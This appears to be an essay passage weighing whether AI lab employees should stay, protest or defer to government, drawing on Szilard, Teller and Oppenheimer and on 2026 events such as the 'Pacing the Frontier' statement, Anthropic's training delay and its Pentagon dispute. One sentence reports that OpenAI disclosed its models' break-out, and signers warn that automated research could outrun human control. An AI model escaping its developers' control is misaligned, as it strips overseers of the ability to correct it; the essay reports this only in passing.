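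Szilard had also underestimated the risk of protesting. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. The exchange appears in Groves and Lindemann (1945), *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Evidence that Szilard had revealed a secret could have led to a charge under the Espionage Act, but Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". He also recalled that Szilard had considered collective refusal before the war, when he favoured an agreement among scientists not to help anyone use chain reactions for lethal purposes.

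The junior signers had less protection. After the war, someone drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's final petition, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate. Few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry. Many could not get security clearance, but others stayed away because they still objected to the work, so retaliation explains only some of the departures.

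Szilard's record is awkward for people who cite him in favour of staying. His appeal reached the president in 1939, when he was telling the government about a weapon it might want, but not in 1945, when he was asking it to hold back one it had paid for. An insider's influence in starting a project is poor evidence that he can restrain it.

### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists did better once they could speak in public. Members of Franck's group helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1945. The next month Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson, who had signed the petition, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public and policymakers.

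That October the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy severely. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos lobbied against it, and Szilard testified before Congress. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon sponsored an alternative, which Truman signed in August 1946. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

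This was a real but limited success. The commission went on making bombs, the military kept a formal say in its work, and the international control that Franck's group had wanted was never established. The campaigners also had advantages that Szilard had lacked in July 1945, including newspapers that would print their views and an undecided Congress. Many still worked for the project, but people outside it now took their expertise seriously. AI staff today are closer to the scientists' position in 1946 than in 1945. They can speak publicly while still employed, and the history gives them more reason for hope about public advocacy than about internal memos.

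### Reasons for staying at an AI lab

Dario Amodei identified with Szilard rather than Oppenheimer in a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and called for checks and balances on AI. In the longer version, Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he argued that Anthropic lowers the chance of civilisational collapse more than it raises it. He also said that he left OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders, and that disagreements over safety were not reason enough: "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision". If staying makes sense only under leaders one trusts, Szilard should have left the Manhattan Project, because the general in charge was collecting evidence against him.

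Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained his reasons more fully when he joined Anthropic in 2025. He wanted to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and to see firsthand how a lab works. He thought AI companies could do useful things that outsiders could not, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and setting an example in testing for it. He guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, but he did not think his decision depended on that, as long as his own work there did good.

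He was as pessimistic about the technology as Coxon. He put the probability that it would destroy humanity's future in double digits, thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He believed a wiser world would forbid the whole enterprise, but he did not think this meant that Anthropic should shut down alone or that worried people should refuse to work there. This position is coherent, but it relies heavily on one employee's judgement, since the same reasoning could justify a useful job at almost any harmful institution.

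Carlsmith knew that joining Anthropic might lead people to trust the company more than they should, and he published his doubts partly to limit that effect. He negotiated the right to write freely about AI, and he needs the company's approval only to write about his own work there. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon more briefly. Stanciuc quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and adding, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". That explains why he trusts his employer, but it does not show that trying is enough. Carlsmith had said that Hubinger's work at Anthropic seemed right to him, whether or not the company did good overall.

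### The July 2026 statement

The nearest modern counterpart to Szilard's petition is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). In it, employees of leading AI companies warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As in 1945, the signers did not ask anyone to stop work, and they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

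A first-day copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 the next day, and it later reached 1,386. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026) dismissed talk of hidden motives and wrote that every signer he knew was sincere. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help people see that others shared their concern, and he wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down rather than wait for the government.

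Unlike Szilard's list, this one includes senior leaders. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The equivalent in 1945 would have been Groves signing the petition. An employee risks little by signing what the chief executive has signed, so the number of signers is weaker evidence of courage than it would have been in 1945, although nearly a quarter of the first-day signers still withheld their names. Executive support also made the statement harder to ignore. But these executives already had some control over the pace of their own companies, and they were asking the government for a way to use it together.

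The statement's effects are hard to separate from those of other events that summer. OpenAI had disclosed its models' break-out only a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked chief executive Sam Altman's new willingness to discuss pacing to that breach. In September, state legislators called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Donald Trump, whose government the signers had petitioned, deflected questions about AI safety and stressed the need to beat China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His administration did later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this fell short of what the signers had requested.

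### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

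The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Research continues while pretraining is delayed, so most of the six weeks is not lost. He thought more highly of Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. He estimated that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much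 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the details.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks can be a large part of a commercial lead and still barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. The two or three days also leave out the main purpose of the delay, which was to make one model safer and harder to steal. If the work succeeds, that benefit could matter more than the lost time, but outsiders cannot yet tell. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic would have moved computing power to other work at this point in its normal cycle anyway.

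There is no public evidence that staff pressure caused the delay. The delay came after the July statement and Coxon's resignation, but also after OpenAI's pauses, amid growing calls for regulation, and less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei had worried about AI risk since before he founded the company, and may not have needed persuading.

### Influence or respectability

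Amodei's theory of influence is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company leads its competitors to copy its practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, worried people have leverage when they choose an employer, but this is not evidence that objecting after they join works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a leading lab draws its rivals into racing for superintelligence as well as for safety, so the benefit of its good practices has to outweigh the harm of the extra speed.

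Showing that insiders change outcomes requires knowing what a company planned to do, who objected, and what it did instead. Enough records survive from 1945 to show that Szilard's petition did not alter the decision. For Anthropic's delay, the public has only the decision and the chief executive's reasons for it. Much better evidence would be a dated internal objection followed by a costly change that competitors facing the same outside pressure did not make, or a case in which staff prevented a release that management wanted. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, might find such cases if the company let them publish their findings.

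If instead the company cited the presence of worried staff to recruits, customers and legislators while its decisions on training and release followed those of its rivals, that would suggest these staff mostly lend it respectability. Employees can test their own influence by writing down in advance which decisions they expect to change, and by when. Carlsmith wrote that he would leave if he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, but he set no date for deciding and named no company decision that would settle the matter.

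## The case for leaving the decision to government: Oppenheimer's conduct and later remarks

Deference to government is the view that those who build a technology should leave decisions about its use to elected authorities. Oppenheimer, who signed the Scientific Panel's advice on using the bomb, was the view's best-known defender among the bomb scientists. Much of what he said about the decision to use the bomb, then and later, defended it or defended leaving it to others, though people tend to remember him for his guilt.

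### The Scientific Panel and Teller's letter

Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, urged the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to ask how they might cooperate. They reported that some scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others believed that immediate military use would save American lives. The panel favoured military use because it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Its members wrote that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy, and "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems it raised. The government used the bomb but largely ignored the advice about allies. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive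 force.

The disclaimer is hard to reconcile with such a firm recommendation, though the panel was answering a question the government had asked. Oppenheimer testified at a 1954 hearing that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, reprinted in Polenberg 2002). He and the others had assumed that an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. Their ignorance is the best argument for deference, since the president could consult generals, diplomats and intercepted Japanese cables, and the physicists could not. It also undermines the panel's advice, because people who know so little about a war have no better basis for endorsing an attack than for opposing one.

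The panel was better placed to judge whether a demonstration could work. But Wellerstein points out in *Martian perspectives* (2012) that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into working out how to use them to end the war without bloodshed. Nobody had seriously tried to design a demonstration when the panel reported that it could propose no adequate one.

Edward Teller, the physicist whom Oppenheimer talked out of circulating Szilard's petition, later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller's memory is unreliable here, because he sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (Teller, 1945), a letter from early July, is better evidence of his views at the time. In it, he wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience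 and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him, but he hardly thought he would start protesting.

Teller mainly argued that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give its makers a voice in how it was used. He thought that responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole. Because they could take it on only if they knew the facts, he wanted the government to lift the secrecy over at least the broad issues. He also thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everyone that another war would be fatal. According to Wellerstein, Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points.

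This is an argument for deferring to the public, but in July 1945 the public knew nothing about the bomb. Teller expected the secrecy to lift once the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the Army had used the bomb. The public could therefore take responsibility only for bombs after the first two. In his memoirs, half a century later, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics. He thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. That would have given the president another option while respecting his authority, so a believer in deference would seem to have had little reason to object.

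Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, denied that the scientists were to blame. Longreads' *A Profile of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023) quotes him as saying that scientists "aren't responsible for the facts that are in nature", and that finding them involves no sin or morals. His argument covers the discovery of fission, but not the human decisions to design the bomb and choose the cities.

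Oppenheimer testified that a committee had gone over the targets with the Los Alamos scientists, and that the scientists never worked harder to speed up the bomb than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan. The panel also dropped its modesty about politics on 17 August, when Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, offered the secretary of war their opinions on the future of national security. Oppenheimer had helped to make the attack succeed while discouraging a colleague from petitioning against it. If a rule that scientists should stay out of politics restrains only those who object, it favours whatever the government already plans.

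### What Oppenheimer said afterwards

On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer met Truman, hoping for international control of atomic energy, and said something about blood on hands. Nobody is known to have written down his words at the time. The historian Bill Black compares the surviving versions in *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023). The earliest is a memo Truman wrote about six months later, which called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and said they had blood on them. In December 1946 Truman claimed to have replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it.

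The harsher versions of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman probably came from Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat who claimed to have been in the room but was not. Black doubts that Truman offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands. In the one version that may come from Oppenheimer, he says "I feel we have blood on our hands", and Truman answers that it will all come out in the wash. Oppenheimer probably did express guilt, his own or his colleagues', but both his words and Truman's reply are known only from secondhand accounts.

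Eight days later, having just resigned as director, he spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. In *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 1945), he listed motives people had given for the work, including fear of an enemy bomb, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that the United States was the country least likely to let atomic weapons lead to disaster. He thought these were all valid, but that the underlying reason was "an organic necessity". He said that scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it, and so "you cannot stop such a thing". This justifies the work and expresses no guilt. The argument is weak, because Rotblat was a scientist and had stopped his own part in the project. Oppenheimer also did not simply defer to the president. He criticised the "insistent note of unilateral responsibility"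 in official statements about atomic weapons, and proposed an international commission and an agreement to make no bombs.

Oppenheimer said in a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), that "the physicists have known sin" in "some sort of crude sense". Time's *Expiation* reported this as a frank admission of science's sense of guilt. But in a 1965 CBS interview, transcribed by VoiceTube, he said he had meant the pride of thinking "we knew what was good for man", not the deaths. On that reading, the remark is closer to an argument for deference than to a confession about Hiroshima. However, he gave this explanation 18 years later, and in the sentence before the original remark he had said that the bombs, as used, dramatised "the inhumanity and evil of modern war". He was probably thinking of both the pride and the deaths.

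In the rest of the lecture, Oppenheimer said that taking responsibility for the uses of scientific work had been very ineffective in the past, and that at worst it gave scientists an excuse to intrude on subjects they did not understand. He said their true responsibility was to the "integrity and vigor" of their science and to communicating what they found. He added that studying physics did not make philosopher-kings.

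In a 1965 NBC documentary, Oppenheimer recalled the New Mexico test of twenty years before and recited "Now I am become death, the destroyer of worlds". His brother Frank remembered him saying only "it worked" at the time. The words come from the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture in which a god persuades a reluctant prince to fight. In *Oppenheimer and the Gita*, Wellerstein (2014) argues that Oppenheimer cast himself as the prince, who accepts a terrible duty, rather than as the destroyer. Oppenheimer also said that if the bomb was needed to end the war and had a chance of doing so, "we thought that was the right thing to do", according to the fuller transcript (NBC News, *J. Robert Oppenheimer “Now I am become death”*, 1965).

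Oppenheimer came closest to publicly admitting guilt in his CBS interview. In CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, he says that someone who plays a meaningful part in more than 100,000 deaths naturally doesn't think of it "with ease". He still believed that the scientists had "a great cause", and he was not confident that a better course had been available. Wellerstein notes that Oppenheimer never said he regretted building the bomb or recommending its use.

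### The hydrogen bomb and the loss of his clearance

Oppenheimer did try to hold back one weapon. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee, which he chaired, met to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All the members present opposed the programme, though they also recommended more and better fission weapons. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer signed a milder statement that the United States could set limits on total war by example. He later testified that they had objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they thought it impossible to build. In 1945, he and Fermi had said they could claim no special competence in this kind of question.

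Few insiders could have been better placed to influence the decision than the committee's members. The government had asked for their advice, they were among the country's most respected scientists, and they agreed with one another. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue anyway. Oppenheimer testified that the committee never again questioned the decision or mentioned the moral and political issues, and from then on advised on how to get the weapon built.

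The remark about "technically sweet" work comes from this part of his testimony. By 1951 Teller and others had found a much better design, and Oppenheimer doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone had it known of that design in 1949. He explained, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He was defending himself against a charge of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so he had reason to sound cooperative. Even so, the remark is more a candid account of how an attractive design can weaken a moral objection than a justification.

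The charge arose from an attack on Oppenheimer's loyalty. In December 1953 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave him a day to end his consultancy quietly or face formal charges. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve. The commission suspended his security clearance that month and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing, as the Energy Department's historian recounts in Breaking Energy. Teller testified against him. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) ruled on whether national security warranted his continued access to secret data, and the majority relied on his character and his communist associations rather than his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer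 Hearing Declassified in Full* quotes the historian Priscilla McMillan, who wrote that the hearing had "undermined respect for independent scientific thinking".

The government did expand its fission arsenal, as the committee had advised, so Oppenheimer, like Szilard, had more influence when he recommended weapons than when he opposed one. Accepting the president's decision did not protect him. In CBS's *Edward R. Murrow Interviews Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that scientists like being asked for their counsel because "everybody likes to be treated as though he knew something". An adviser who wants to be asked again therefore has a reason to stop arguing once a decision has gone against him.

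### Oppenheimer in arguments about AI

Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark when people asked how he could work on potentially dangerous technology. He no longer does. In 2019, Sam Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer to a Times reporter, saying that technology happens because it is possible. That is close to Oppenheimer's farewell speech, but his testimony about the hydrogen bomb suggests that even if the weapon was bound to come eventually, its timing depended on a few people's work. He said that without the good ideas of 1951 the United States would probably not have had the weapon by 1954, and he named Teller as the principal inventor.

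In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted new comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but, according to The Guardian's *How AI firm Anthropic wound up in the Pentagon’s crosshairs* (2026), refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that can kill without human input. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of one key discussion.

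Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's "best and final" offer hours before the deadline, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026). Trump announced a six-month phase-out of the company's government work. By 2 March OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune reported that Altman defended it while admitting the "optics don't look good".

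*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) sides with the government. It opens with a scene from the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which Truman waves a handkerchief at the physicist and tells him that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg calls this one of the film's most historically grounded exchanges. But it is doubtful that Truman waved a handkerchief, and the film has him say directly to Oppenheimer a version of what he probably told Acheson months later.

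Torenberg's argument does not depend on the scene. He imagines that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds has built the bomb. It offers Truman a demonstration, or a weapon with a kill switch that disarms it over cities, while keeping an unrestricted arsenal of its own. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious and that the US government will not always be the most responsible steward of a technology. But he argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, the only choice left is "whom to entrust" with its military use, and that anyone who opposes the government's claim must explain why someone else deserves that power.

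He published the essay for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests heavily in AI and defence companies, including OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril. The firm's financial interest in the outcome is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it.

Torenberg is right that a company that keeps full use of a decisive weapon while rationing the government's access holds power that nobody voted to give it. But McBombalds has the only bombs in the middle of a world war, whereas the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within days. A supplier that declines two uses does not decide for the country while the government can buy elsewhere, though it would come much closer to doing so if every capable supplier refused. McBombalds also leaves out that trusting a government with such decisions makes sense only if citizens can hold it to account, which mass surveillance makes harder by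 secretly watching them.

Others have used Oppenheimer to criticise Anthropic for working with the military at all. In *America Doesn't Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, Forever Wars asked what the company thought would happen when it sold frontier AI to the Pentagon: "Bro, did you not see Oppenheimer?" The Atlantic's *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment*, which AI the News That's Fit to Prompt (2026) summarises under the same title, linked nuclear utopianism to AI utopianism. It presented Amodei as watching his creation run on classified military networks and reportedly assist strikes on Venezuela and Iran. The two men are alike in that both supplied the armed forces and then had limited control over what followed. But Oppenheimer never tried to withhold the atomic bomb, and had no power to, while Amodei could refuse the Pentagon's terms and did.

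### Deference inside a private company

In 1945, leaving the decision to government meant leaving it to a president who commanded the army that owned the bombs. An AI employee who keeps quiet about a dangerous release usually leaves the decision to a chief executive. Deference to elected authority doesn't support that silence and, if anything, is a reason to press for laws to put such decisions under public control, as Coxon's complaint about private companies gambling with other people's lives also suggests.

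Defenders of deference can reply that lab staff have no democratic mandate either. If a thousand engineers force their employer to drop a defence contract, they have changed national policy without being elected, and a different thousand might use the same power for something worse. Knowing how to train a model gives them no more insight into China's intentions than the physicists had into Japan's. This is a good argument against letting staff set policy, but it applies equally to the executives they would be overruling, so it gives employees no reason to defer to those executives.

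The case for leaving the decision to government also depends on Teller's condition that the people must know the facts. Staff may know what an unreleased model can do, how it failed its safety tests, and what their company has agreed to do for the military. Voters know much less, because commercial confidentiality and classified contracts keep such facts from them, as wartime secrecy did in 1945. An employee who wants the government to decide, but helps to hide these facts from it and from the public, relies on only half of Teller's argument. Meeting his condition does not require publishing details that would help an attacker, since Teller asked only for openness about the broad issues.

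Teller thought that expertise brought a duty to inform but no special say in the decision, while Szilard thought that those who alone understood the choice had to take a moral position on it. A duty to refuse to work on a weapon seems to come from taking part in the work more than from expertise. It would apply to a technician who understood what the bomb was for as much as to the laboratory's director, though an expert may see sooner where the work is leading. The hardest case is someone who has raised objections with the people entitled to decide and then seen them go ahead. After January 1950 Oppenheimer went on helping with the hydrogen bomb. Deference to the government did not require this, because a president's right to decide that the country will build a weapon does not oblige any particular scientist to work on it.
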